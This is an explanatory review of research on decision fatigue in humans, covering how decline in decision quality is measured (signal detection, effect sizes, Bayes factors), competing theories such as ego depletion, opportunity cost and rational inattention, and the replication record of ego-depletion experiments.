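# Decision fatigue: does the quality of human choices fall over a long series of decisions?

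## What decision fatigue claims and how a decline is measured

Decision fatigue is the claim that people make worse decisions after making many in a row. Researchers have looked for it among judges, doctors, nurses and financial analysts, and in laboratory experiments. Much of the recent work comes from medicine, where some authors already call for policies to counter it.

A person might approve or reject 200 items in a working day, such as loan applications, X-ray images or texts from an AI system, spending about two minutes on each. Decision fatigue implies that this person will judge item 180 less well than item 5, and that the 179 earlier decisions are the reason. Both claims need evidence, because quality can fall over a day for reasons unconnected with deciding, and a reviewer can behave differently at item 180 without judging any worse.

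### What the term covers

Researchers define decision fatigue in different ways. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, use the common definition, that the quality of a person's decisions deteriorates after a long period of deciding. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, reviewed 82 studies, found the term inconsistently defined, and proposed a new definition: a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier effortful ones builds up. Under the new definition, but not the common one, a reviewer who starts skimming in the afternoon has decision fatigue even if they still get every item right. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (2026), a study of intensive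 care physicians, also interprets the new definition as a shift in strategy rather than simply a rise in errors. *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices* (2025) gives "choice overload" as another name for decision fatigue, though that phrase usually means trouble with too many options in a single choice. The common definition is more useful to anyone who relies on the reviewer's verdicts, because what matters to them is whether the quality falls.

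Decision fatigue gets confused with related ideas such as ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task weakens performance on the next. The idea of decision fatigue grew out of that theory but doesn't depend on it, since late decisions might be worse even if no such resource exists. Ego depletion also covers acts of self-control that involve no choice, and its experiments are short. *The Strength Model of Self-Control in Sport and Exercise Psychology* (2016) contrasts a five-minute depletion task with a 90-minute task from research on mental fatigue.

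Mental fatigue is tiredness and unwillingness to continue after long mental effort of any kind. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) treat decision fatigue as a special case of it in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, a study of nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. To show that deciding has an effect of its own, a researcher would need to compare the person making decisions with someone who spent the same hours on equally hard work without decisions, and court or clinic records don't include such a person. Researchers also disagree about whether ego depletion, self-control and mental fatigue are separate phenomena, so Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025) put all three under one heading in *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*.

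The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a watching task goes on. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watching for brief targets missed more of them as the session went on. Mackworth's watchers rarely had to respond, whereas a reviewer must respond to every item. This difference shrinks when bad items are rare, so a reviewer who expects one bad item in a hundred is doing nearly the same task as a watcher.

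Boredom is an unpleasant state of wanting to do something meaningful and feeling unable to. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that fatigue signals the value of rest, while boredom signals the value of exploring something else. They quote the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1912 defined fatigue as "that diminution in efficiency which rest can cure". In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026), in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, describe experiments in which people worked at a demanding computer task until their performance dropped below a threshold they did not know about. Some lasted 9 minutes and some 120. Boredom was their most prominent feeling during the task, but a researcher who asked only about fatigue would have recorded fatigue.

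Hunger depends on the time since the last meal, whatever the person has been doing. A lunch break both feeds the reviewer and interrupts the run of decisions, so either hunger or decision fatigue could explain a recovery after lunch. The same ambiguity affects the best-known result in the field, the study of Israeli judges who granted parole far more often in the morning and after food breaks.

### Choices, effort and correctness

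The easiest thing to count is which option people choose, since courts and hospitals already record it. If decision fatigue is real, tired people should drift towards the default, the option that needs least effort or justification. But researchers have to decide which option that is. For a parole judge it is presumably denial. For a doctor, according to *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026), it is an antibiotic prescription, which satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short. For the reviewer of 200 items it might be approving each one as it stands, or rejecting each one if only wrong approvals bring blame. Andersson and colleagues object that the direction of the drift is seldom obvious beforehand and is easy to rationalise afterwards.

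Speed and effort are more direct measures of decision fatigue as Maier and colleagues define it, but they are just as hard to interpret. Andersson and colleagues left call length out of their main hypotheses because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions and finish sooner, or might need more time to take in each answer. Similarly, a reviewer who handles item 180 in half the time of item 5 may have stopped caring or may have become better at the job.

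Decision fatigue is a claim about the correctness of decisions, and measuring correctness requires a known right answer. In a screening experiment, the researcher plants items whose status is known in advance. Nobody can do that with a parole request, so most field studies measure choices and infer their quality. Readers lose track of this inference. For example, *Clinical decision fatigue as a reversible state* (2026) describes the Swedish study as a test of whether "decision accuracy" declined over a shift, but Andersson and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They measured how urgent nurses rated each call and how often a nurse gave the rating that he or she most often gave to calls of that type.

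Choices can change without getting worse. Suppose a reviewer approves 50% of items in the morning and 63% in the afternoon. The reviewer may have grown careless, or may have been too strict in the morning, or the afternoon items may have been better.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people tell good items from bad ones and how readily they say yes. Each item gives the reviewer an impression of its quality. Good items give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer approves items whose impression is above a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad items, in units of their spread. Response bias is the reviewer's leaning towards one answer, measured by the position of the cut-off.

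Two proportions are enough to calculate both. The hit rate is the share of good items that the reviewer approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer approves. Wylie, Román and colleagues (2026), in *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

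Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means the decision-maker leans towards approval. The table uses invented numbers for a day with 50 good and 50 bad items in each half, and shows two possible afternoons.

| | Good items approved (hits) | Bad items approved (false alarms) | Total approved | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
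|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, items 1–100 | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 50 | 84 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Afternoon with a looser cut-off | 47 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 63 | 81 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Afternoon with poorer discrimination | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With the looser cut-off, the reviewer approves 13 more items and still tells good from bad exactly as well as before. Whether the verdicts are worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The reviewer wrongly rejects five fewer good items and wrongly approves eight more bad ones, which is a net improvement if a wrong rejection does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong approval. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) points out that people can deliberately move the cut-off to take such differences into account. If the job is to stop dangerous items, though, the same shift does real harm,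 even though it changes only the reviewer's bias.

The afternoon with poorer discrimination is more worrying for anyone who studies records, because errors nearly double, from 16 to 30, while the approval rate stays at 50%. An analyst who had only the approval rate would report no fatigue.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same complaint about vigilance research, where many experimenters count only the signals people catch. Lost sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. If watchers already make almost no false alarms, false alarms can hardly fall further, and the two explanations can't be told apart. A test of the reviewer therefore needs a fair number of bad items as well as good ones.

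Sensitivity and bias can also change together. Wylie and colleagues analysed data from 85 healthy adults who did letter-memory tasks in blocks of four and a half minutes and rated their fatigue on a 100-point scale. People who reported more fatigue had a lower d′ and, on average, a stricter criterion, though among older people doing the easier task, more fatigue went with a looser criterion. d′ was only about 0.4 lower at the top of the fatigue scale than at the bottom, compared with average values of 3.2 on the harder task and 4.3 on the easier one.

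### Why item 180 may not resemble item 5

The main alternative to fatigue as an explanation for any pattern across a series of decisions is that later cases differ from earlier ones. If an office clears its simple cases first and leaves the messy ones for the afternoon, approvals will fall through the day even if the reviewer never tires. Andersson and colleagues saw something similar in their data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight. The difference is more likely due to different people calling at midnight, when ordinary clinics are closed, than to fatigue.

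Reviewers also change, and sometimes they improve. Wylie and colleagues found an average d′ of 3.24 in a first session and 4.21 in a second. This gain looks like the result of practice, and it is far larger than the loss that went with fatigue. Practice could hide a real decline early in a new job.

If software shuffles the 200 items, hard ones are as likely to land at position 5 as at position 180, so any trend beyond chance must come from the reviewer rather than the items. Shuffling doesn't identify the cause, because boredom, hunger, practice and general tiredness also change with position. Working institutions rarely shuffle their cases. The Swedish advice line came close, because incoming calls reached nurses in a practically random order, so a tired nurse and a fresh one working at the same hour got comparable callers. Callers at eight in the morning may still differ from callers at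 midnight, so a fair comparison has to stay within the same hours.

The usual substitute is statistical controls, which compare late items with early items of the same recorded type or difficulty. They can adjust only for differences that were recorded. If the scheduler knew which cases would be awkward but did not record this, no adjustment can remove the effect of that knowledge on the order of cases.

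Preregistration means publicly stating the hypotheses and method before seeing the data. It limits the analyst's choices but does nothing about the order of decisions. It matters more for decision fatigue than for most topics because a researcher can use clock time, the number of cases so far or the time since a break as a proxy for fatigue, and can look for its effect on approvals, speed, referrals or the use of round numbers. That makes twelve possible tests. If the tests were independent and fatigue had no effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck would be about 46%. Andersson and colleagues regard this freedom to choose among tests as the main problem in the existing literature, so they used a registered report, a study whose hypotheses and analysis a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

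### Measures of size and strength

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. Goodman and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, and with a d of 0.8, about 71% of the time.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers mostly use the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a reviewer approves 40% of items early and 50% late, the odds of approval rise from 0.67 to 1, an odds ratio of 1.5. Andersson and colleagues treat that as equivalent to a d of 0.2, which is small by convention but here means ten more approvals per hundred items.

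A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A value of 5 in favour of fatigue means that the data are five times more probable if fatigue has the predicted effect than if it has none, and a value of 1/5 means the reverse. A Bayes factor can therefore be evidence that an effect is absent, which an ordinary non-significant result cannot. Its size depends partly on how large an effect the analyst assumes fatigue would have. It is also not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who initially thinks decision fatigue is twenty times more likely to be real than not, and then sees a Bayes factor of 10 against it, should still think it twice as likely to be real as not.

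## Why repeated decisions might wear people down

Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have proposed several reasons why making one decision might make the next one worse. They disagree mainly about whether a tired person can no longer decide well or has become less willing to make the effort. The difference matters because a bonus for accuracy might make an unwilling reviewer of 200 items careful again, but would do little for one who was no longer able to decide well.

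### A limited store of self-control

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited store, and later extended it to decisions. In their account, every choice uses some of this store, choices that call for self-control use more, and a person whose store is low prefers options that use less of it. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, note that Baumeister and colleagues presented this process as distinct from the general effects of effort and tiredness. If Baumeister's group is right, an hour of choosing should affect a person in a way that an hour of equally hard work without choices does not.

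Rest, food and experiences that lift a person's mood should all refill the store. The effect of incentives is harder to predict, because Baumeister allowed for two reasons why a tired person might take the easy option. The store may be empty, in which case a bonus can't help. Or the person may be saving what is left, and a bonus should then lead them to use some of it, leaving less for later decisions. A reviewer who is saving should also use more near the end of the day, when there is nothing left to save for.

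Nobody has identified the resource. Glucose was the usual candidate, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that studies have found no relation between glucose levels and executive function, the set of abilities people use to hold a goal in mind and override habits. They also note that seeing accounts for some of the brain's largest glucose demands, so if glucose were the resource, recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic. Thinking hard may still use extra energy in some other way. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) put the share of the brain's energy budget that varies with mental demand at about 20%, which they consider too large to ignore. The bigger problem for the theory is that a large preregistered replication in 2016 mostly failed to reproduce the laboratory effect.

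### Falling back on the status quo

The resource theory alone does not predict which option a tired person will choose. In the status-quo version, changing the existing situation takes more justification, and so more of the resource, than leaving it alone. Shai Danziger and colleagues suggested this explanation for their results on Israeli parole judges. Because only granting parole changes a prisoner's situation, a tiring judge should deny it more often, then grant it more often again after a break.

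Daljord and colleagues noticed that if changing the status quo uses more of the resource, then the kind of decisions a person has made should matter as well as the number. Suppose that approving an item as it stands is the status quo, and that two reviewers have each judged 50 items, one rejecting 5 and the other 25. The one who rejected 25 should be more depleted and so more likely to approve item 51, so a run of bad items should make it easier for the next bad item to get through. Finding this pattern would not prove the theory, because a reviewer who felt that 25 rejections were already too many would behave in the same way. Finding the opposite would be strong evidence against it. When Daljord and colleagues looked for the pattern in parole records, they largely did not find it.

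### The value of doing something else

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, explain mental effort without assuming a store that runs out. Executive function can serve only a few tasks at once, so a reviewer who uses it to check a loan application cannot use it for something else. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost of checking. Kurzban and colleagues propose that people experience the weighing of this cost against the task's benefits as a feeling of effort. When the alternatives look better than the task, the task feels harder and the person puts less into it.

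The alternative can be daydreaming, which is immediately pleasant and always available. A demanding task leaves less room for it than an easy one, so people give up more by doing the demanding task. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, Kurzban and colleagues also expect that long work for a fixed reward will seem less and less worthwhile, so people will gradually reduce their effort.

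It is not obvious why the bargain should get worse. Daydreaming is presumably as pleasant at item 5 as at item 180, and the pay is the same. Agrawal and colleagues say that a complete theory has to name the alternatives and explain why their value changes over time. Their own answer for fatigue is replay. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire in sequences that retrace routes an animal has taken or might take, and they do this mostly while the animal stands still, rests or sleeps. Agrawal and colleagues treat replay as a way of learning more from experience one already has. Because replay and action compete for the same machinery, a person has to stop in order to do it. They give the value of stopping for one replay as

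γ^τ × G − (1 − γ^τ) × V

where G is the gain in future reward from the replay, V is the reward the person expects from carrying on at once, τ is the time a replay takes relative to an action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that measures how much a reward loses by coming one step later. When the result is positive, rest is worth more than work, and the person feels tired. Replay is fast. With their estimate of 0.04 for τ and a γ of, say, 0.95, a replay is worthwhile if G is more than about 0.2% of V.

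In their simulations, an agent learning to find a reward on a grid did not replay at first, because it had nothing to learn from. It replayed a lot while working out the task, and stopped once its behaviour had become automatic. It replayed less on an easier grid. If fatigue works like this, hard tasks should tire people more than easy ones, and a reviewer with years of practice on routine items should feel little fatigue. That reviewer may well be bored, though, because in this account the value of exploring something else grows with each item completed on the same job.

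Both parts of the theory imply that what a person does during a break matters more than its length. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments by Helton and Russell (2015), who interrupted a watching task in several ways. People who rested did best afterwards, followed by people who did a word-matching task. Next came people who did letter-detection or spatial-memory tasks, which had more in common with the watching task, and people who carried on without a break did worst. These results fit the replay theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that any ability recovers while it is not in use.

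Opportunity-cost theorists generally expect incentives to work, because a higher reward makes the task more worthwhile relative to the alternatives. The replay formula implies that the effect depends on which items the reward covers. Doubling the pay for all future items doubles both G and V, so it does not change whether the person rests. A bonus for only the next ten items raises V by more than G, so it should keep the person working.

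The evidence that opportunity costs wear people down is mixed. Otto and colleagues cite studies in which these costs partly explained changes in people's effort, fatigue and boredom. In other experiments, researchers made an alternative task better paid or more enjoyable. Making it more enjoyable changed how effortful and boring people found the main task, but neither pay nor enjoyment affected their speed or their accuracy, which matters most to those who depend on the decisions.

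### Glutamate in the prefrontal cortex

One proposed biological explanation came out of experiments that lasted about a working day. In one by Blain and colleagues (2016), described by Agrawal and colleagues, people spent six hours on either easy or hard memory and task-switching exercises. Every half hour, they also chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Performance on the exercises held steady in both groups, but the hard group increasingly chose the smaller, sooner rewards.

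*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison, with the addition of brain scans that measure chemical concentrations. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate, which neurons use to signal to each other, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region people rely on for self-control and planning. The visual cortex showed no such difference. The hard group had also shifted towards choosing rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Wiehler and colleagues propose that glutamate builds up as the region is used, that too much of it may be harmful, and that the brain limits the build-up by making the region harder to activate.

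If this explanation is right, tired people should prefer whatever needs least control, and recovery should depend on time away from demanding work rather than on a snack or a better mood. Incentives should still help, since activating the region has become harder but not impossible. The experiment shows only that glutamate and impatience rose together in the same group. To show that one causes the other, a researcher would have to change glutamate levels and see whether choices changed too. Participants were also tired by memory and switching exercises, so the result is evidence about mental fatigue in general rather than about deciding in particular.

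### Rational inattention

Rational inattention, an economic theory introduced by Christopher Sims, is about how much a sensible person should find out before choosing when finding out takes effort. The economists Matějka and McKay applied it to choices among separate options, such as approving or rejecting, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. In their model, the person starts with beliefs about which option is likely to be best, chooses how closely to look, and then picks the option that seems best.

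Looking costs λ for each unit of information. The amount of information is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. Matějka and McKay offer an intuitive reading of this cost, in which the person asks a series of yes-or-no questions and pays for each one. They prove that the best strategy leads to choosing option i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ·e^(vᵢ/λ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ·e^(vⱼ/λ)

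where vᵢ is what option i would actually pay in the case at hand and pᵢ is how often the person chooses option i over all cases. The p terms carry what the person expects before looking, and the exponential terms carry the facts of the case. If looking is cheap, the facts dominate. If looking is expensive, the person mostly does what is usually right.

Andersson and colleagues model decision fatigue as a rise in λ, reasoning that taking in information is harder when one is tired. Their prediction that tired nurses will fall back on their own most common rating follows directly from the model. To test it, they use each nurse's usual ratings as a proxy for beliefs that can't be observed. Their other prediction, that urgency ratings will rise, also requires assuming that a high rating is the safe way to save effort.

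The reviewer of 200 items makes a convenient example. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's fatigue. Suppose that a correct verdict pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and 70% of items are good. Write x for e^(1/λ) and p for the share of all items the reviewer approves. The formula then gives

P(approve a good item) = p·x ÷ (p·x + 1 − p)

P(approve a bad item) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)·x)

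Approvals of good and bad items have to add up to p, so 0.7 times the first probability plus 0.3 times the second must equal p. Solving for p gives

p = (0.7(1 + x) − 1) ÷ (x − 1)

and the share of correct verdicts works out as x ÷ (1 + x).

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 28.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Information taken in per item, in bits | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 97% | 84% | 70% |
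| Good items approved | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Bad items caught | 92% | 58% | 0% |
| All items approved | 71% | 79% | 100% |

The formula for p holds only when reading is worthwhile for the reviewer. When λ is above about 1.18, the best strategy is to approve everything unread, as in the last column.

Doubling λ from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers overall accuracy by 13 points, mostly because the reviewer approves more bad items. Of the 200 items, 60 are bad, and the reviewer misses 5 of them when λ is 0.3 and 25 when it is 0.6. Wrong rejections of good items rise only from 2 to about 7. The approval rate rises by just 8 points, even though five times as many bad items get through. Under signal detection theory, the same change lowers d′ from about 3.6 to 1.9 and moves the criterion from about −0.4 to −0.7, so the reviewer is both worse at telling good items from bad and more inclined to approve.

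The reviewer in this example is behaving sensibly. When λ is 0.6, the strategy in the middle column is worth 0.74 per item after subtracting the effort of attention, compared with 0.70 for approving everything unread and about 0.69 for keeping up the 97% standard. An employer who is harmed by missed items but doesn't bear the effort of attention will prefer the 97% standard.

A tired reviewer drifts towards whichever verdict is usually right. If 70% of items were bad, the reviewer would lean towards rejection and the catch rate would hardly fall. If half were bad, accuracy would still fall from 97% to 84%, but the errors would split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, so the approval rate would stay at 50%. In the status-quo theory, by contrast, the default is whichever verdict needs the least justification.

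Matějka and McKay show that multiplying all payoffs in the model by a number is equivalent to dividing λ by that number, so doubling the reward for correct verdicts would return a reviewer with a λ of 0.6 to 97% accuracy. Sims also used a version in which people can process only a fixed amount of information. If fatigue reduced that capacity to 0.25 bits per item, accuracy would be 84% regardless of pay.

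Rational inattention does not explain why the cost of attention, λ, should be higher at item 180 than at item 5, because the model does not include elapsed time or earlier decisions. The other theories offer possible reasons, such as glutamate buildup, the growing appeal of doing something else, or a shrinking resource. Given a higher λ, the model can then predict how choices change. A break helps to the extent that it lowers λ.

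### Findings that would tell the theories apart

An unannounced bonus late in a long session is probably the most informative test of why accuracy falls. If accuracy returns to its early level, the reviewer still had the ability, which is evidence against the idea that a mental resource has run out or that capacity has shrunk. If accuracy stays low despite a bonus large enough to matter, lost motivation is a poor explanation. A recovery followed by an unusually steep fall would fit the idea that people ration a limited resource. Measuring accuracy requires planted items with known answers.

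Researchers could also test these theories by interrupting reviewers halfway and giving them food, quiet rest, or a different but equally hard task. If reviewers recovered after the hard task, that would favour the opportunity-cost theories over the resource and glutamate theories, which both imply that more demanding work should worsen fatigue. If they recovered only after food, that would favour the resource theory, or suggest that they were simply hungry.

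A researcher could separate rational inattention from the status-quo theory with a task in which the answer that is usually correct is not the easy one. Suppose that 70% of items are bad, the reviewers know this, and every rejection needs a written reason. As the day goes on, the status-quo theory predicts more approvals, while rational inattention predicts more rejections, as long as writing the reason takes little effort compared with judging the item.

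Few existing studies make such comparisons, and the theories are often loose enough to fit any result. Otto and colleagues show this with opportunity cost, the value of the next-best use of the mind. In a standard memory task, people compare each letter with the one shown two or three places earlier, and they find three places more effortful. If the next-best use of the mind is daydreaming and its value is the same in both versions, the theory predicts no difference in effort. If people can still daydream during the task, but less in the harder version, the theory predicts the difference they report. Otto and colleagues conclude that the definition of opportunity cost may be "under-constrained". Otto and Daw, in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, define it differently, as the cost of time, which people weigh against the harder work of acting faster.

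Combining theories makes them even harder to test. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy costs, opportunity costs and limits on processing with a fourth cause, the gradual weakening of the brain's effort-related processing units as a task goes on. All four may be real, but a model that includes them all can fit almost any decline. Daljord and colleagues left their broader theory of fatigue untested because it could fit a wider range of patterns than the status-quo theory.

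A theory that allows for change in either direction also gains less support from data that fit it. Suppose that approvals clearly rise over a day. If one theory predicted a rise and another allowed equally for a rise or a fall, the Bayes factor in favour of the second is about half as large, because only half of its probability was on a rise. If its supporters choose the direction after seeing the data and then calculate as though they had predicted it, they overstate their evidence by about a factor of two, before counting any freedom they had in choosing what to measure.

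Rational inattention is easier to prove wrong when the payoffs and the share of good items are known, because overall accuracy then determines λ, which determines the model's other predictions. Suppose a reviewer is 84% accurate, 70% of items are good, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The model predicts that the reviewer will catch about 58% of the bad items and approve about 95% of the good ones, and that approvals and rejections will be right equally often. A reviewer who caught 84% of the bad items and approved 84% of the good ones would have the same overall accuracy but would contradict the model.

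## Laboratory experiments on self-control and choosing

Laboratory researchers can control how many decisions people make and in what order, unlike researchers who rely on court or clinic records. Most laboratory researchers have tested ego depletion rather than decision fatigue, though a few have compared people who made choices with people who did not.

### The two-task design

In a typical ego-depletion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions of a first task, only one of which requires much self-control. Everyone then does the same second task, which looks unrelated but also requires self-control. If self-control draws on a limited store, people who did the demanding version should do worse on the second task. Random assignment removes the problem of later cases differing from earlier ones, but the result can still mislead if the two versions differ in something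 besides self-control, such as length or unpleasantness, or if the second task measures self-control badly.

Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice introduced the theory with this design in 1998. Their abstract, which a blog reposted as *ego depletion is active self limited* (2020), describes four experiments. In the best known, people who made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. In another, people who suppressed their emotions then solved fewer anagrams. In a third, people who had done a task that required a lot of self-regulation more often chose the option that required no action.

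In the remaining experiment, people who made a meaningful personal choice to do something relevant to their own attitudes also gave up sooner on the puzzles. This was weak evidence about decision fatigue, because it involved a single choice rather than a long series. Moller, Deci and Ryan reported in 2006 that people who freely chose their favourite option showed no depletion.

### Choosing compared with considering

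Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues (2008) did the laboratory work closest to decision fatigue, in *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control*. They had some people make many choices and others look at similar material without choosing, then measured everyone's self-control. In the first experiment, some students chose 292 times, between occupations or between products such as T-shirts, candles and shampoo. Other students rated how often they had used the same products. Each student then received 20 small cups of a drink mixed with vinegar and earned five cents for every cup they drank. The table gives the experiments in which the groups differed mainly in whether they chose. The d values are calculated from the published averages and spreads, assuming groups of equal size.

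| Choosing task | Comparison task | People | Later measure | After choosing | After comparison | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 292 choices among products and occupations | Rating past use of the products | 30 | Ounces of vinegar drink | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| The same | Writing opinions of eight advertisements | 30 | Ounces of vinegar drink | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Choices among products | Writing opinions of eight advertisements | 25 | Seconds with an arm in ice water | 28 | 67 | 1.0 |
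| Picking future college courses | Reading about the same courses | 24 | Minutes of maths practice, out of 15 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| 35 choices about the content of their psychology course | Reading the same material | 40 | Minutes on unsolvable puzzles | 9.1 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Choices about the content of their psychology course | Reading the same material | 40 | Minutes of multiplication practice, out of 30 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 0.7 |
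| Configuring a computer on Dell's website | Forming preferences without selecting anything | 64, in three groups | Seconds spent on anagrams | 379 | 514 | 0.6 |

Vohs and colleagues improved the design as they went. In the second experiment they matched the length of the two tasks, and in the ice-water experiment a second experimenter, who didn't know which task each person had done, took the measurement. The results were hard to attribute to mood, because the researchers found no difference in mood between the groups whenever they measured it.

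The Dell experiment came closest to isolating the act of choosing. Its third group clicked on options that someone else had already picked, and lasted 571 seconds on the anagrams. People who had only weighed the options did not differ reliably from people who had only clicked, so Vohs and colleagues concluded that committing to an option takes effort beyond thinking about it. The statistical evidence for this is fragile, because the difference between choosing and deliberating only just passed the 5% threshold, and the researchers openly reported that they had tested 12 more people after an inconclusive result from the first 52. Adding people after checking the result raises the chance of a false positive.

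Another experiment, with 100 students, tested the effect of making more choices. Some picked items for an online wedding gift list for 4 minutes and some for 12, while a third group thought about their route home. Everyone was then shown a video that turned out to be mostly static. Those who had chosen for 12 minutes waited longer than the third group before telling anyone. Those who had chosen for 4 minutes waited longer only if they had not expected to enjoy the task. This pattern would fit fatigue that grows with each decision. But the third group had not looked at any products, so the delay could have come from browsing for 12 minutes rather than from choosing.

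Vohs and colleagues also approached 96 shoppers at a mall in Salt Lake City, 58 of whom agreed to take part. Shoppers who reported making more choices that day, and thinking harder about them, got fewer sums right, even after the researchers adjusted for shopping time and tiredness. This is only a correlation, and it could arise if people who put more effort into shopping care less about arithmetic.

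The experiments were very small. With 15 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so any significant result will look large. If the true effect was 0.62, the average in the published literature at the time, each of the six experiments with two groups had a 30% to 50% chance of producing a significant result, and the chance that all six would do so was about 1 in 300. All six did, so either choosing is far more depleting than the other tasks researchers have used, or some unsuccessful experiments or analyses went unreported.

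Even if the results are sound, they do not show that later decisions get worse. Vohs and colleagues measured what people did after choosing, but none of the tasks was a further series of choices. The vinegar and ice water tests measured willingness to put up with something unpleasant. The closest measure of quality was the multiplication practice, in which people who had chosen made more errors per problem. In the experiment on college courses, people who had chosen practised for less time but solved about as many problems correctly. A loan reviewer who became less willing to put up with discomfort over the day might still judge applications well.

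There appears to be no direct replication of these experiments. The closest is a 2025 attempt by Vargo and colleagues to repeat a 2011 study by Usta and Häubl on depletion and people's willingness to let others decide for them. FORRT's replication atlas lists the attempt as a failure under *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*. Because the 2011 study used a different procedure, this failure is only weak evidence about the 2008 results. Their credibility depends mostly on how well the two-task design has replicated elsewhere.

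### How the effect shrank

In 2010, Hagger and colleagues combined 198 comparisons from published depletion experiments and found an average effect size of d = 0.62, which many psychologists thought settled the matter. With an effect of that size, a random person from the undepleted group would outperform a random person from the depleted group about 67% of the time.

An average of published studies can mislead if null results go unpublished. Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same collection and estimated that a typical experiment in it had about a 55% chance of producing a significant result. About 76% had done so, which suggests that researchers had left many null results unpublished. They then used a correction called the precision-effect test. Without selective publication, small and large studies should find the same effect on average. If small studies find bigger effects, those with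 weak results probably went unpublished. The test fits a line to the relationship between study size and effect, and uses it to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. According to the review *Cognitive Reserve?*, the correction eliminated and even slightly reversed the depletion effect.

Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used the distribution of significant results to estimate that 13% of all the studies run should have been significant, whereas 69% of published results were. At that rate, up to 34% of the significant findings could be false positives, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 84%. These corrections rely on guesses about unpublished studies, and critics disputed Carter's on technical grounds. New experiments could avoid the problem if their results were published whatever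 they showed.

Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated the first large replication, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*. Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 people with the same computer tasks. Participants did an easy or demanding letter-detection task, then a test of how well they ignored distracting information. The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Discover Magazine reported that 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect. Two found a significant effect in the predicted direction, and a third found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

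The second project found a small effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), Dang, Barker and colleagues chose a procedure that had produced a d of 0.48 in an earlier preregistered experiment. The depleted group named the colours of 256 words, most of which spelled a different colour. For the other group, the word and the colour always matched. Then a sign flashed on one side of the screen, and people had to identify a letter that appeared for a tenth of a second on the other side. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the d for errors was 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Both groups got roughly 40% of trials wrong, and the depleted group made about two more errors per hundred trials.

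When Dang and colleagues excluded 340 people who did so badly on the letter task that they may have been guessing, the d for reaction times rose to 0.16, but the d for errors stayed at 0.10. Dang and colleagues had not preregistered this exclusion, so the higher figure deserves less weight. They calculated that an experiment would need 1,571 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. Most of the 2008 choice experiments had between 12 and 20 per group.

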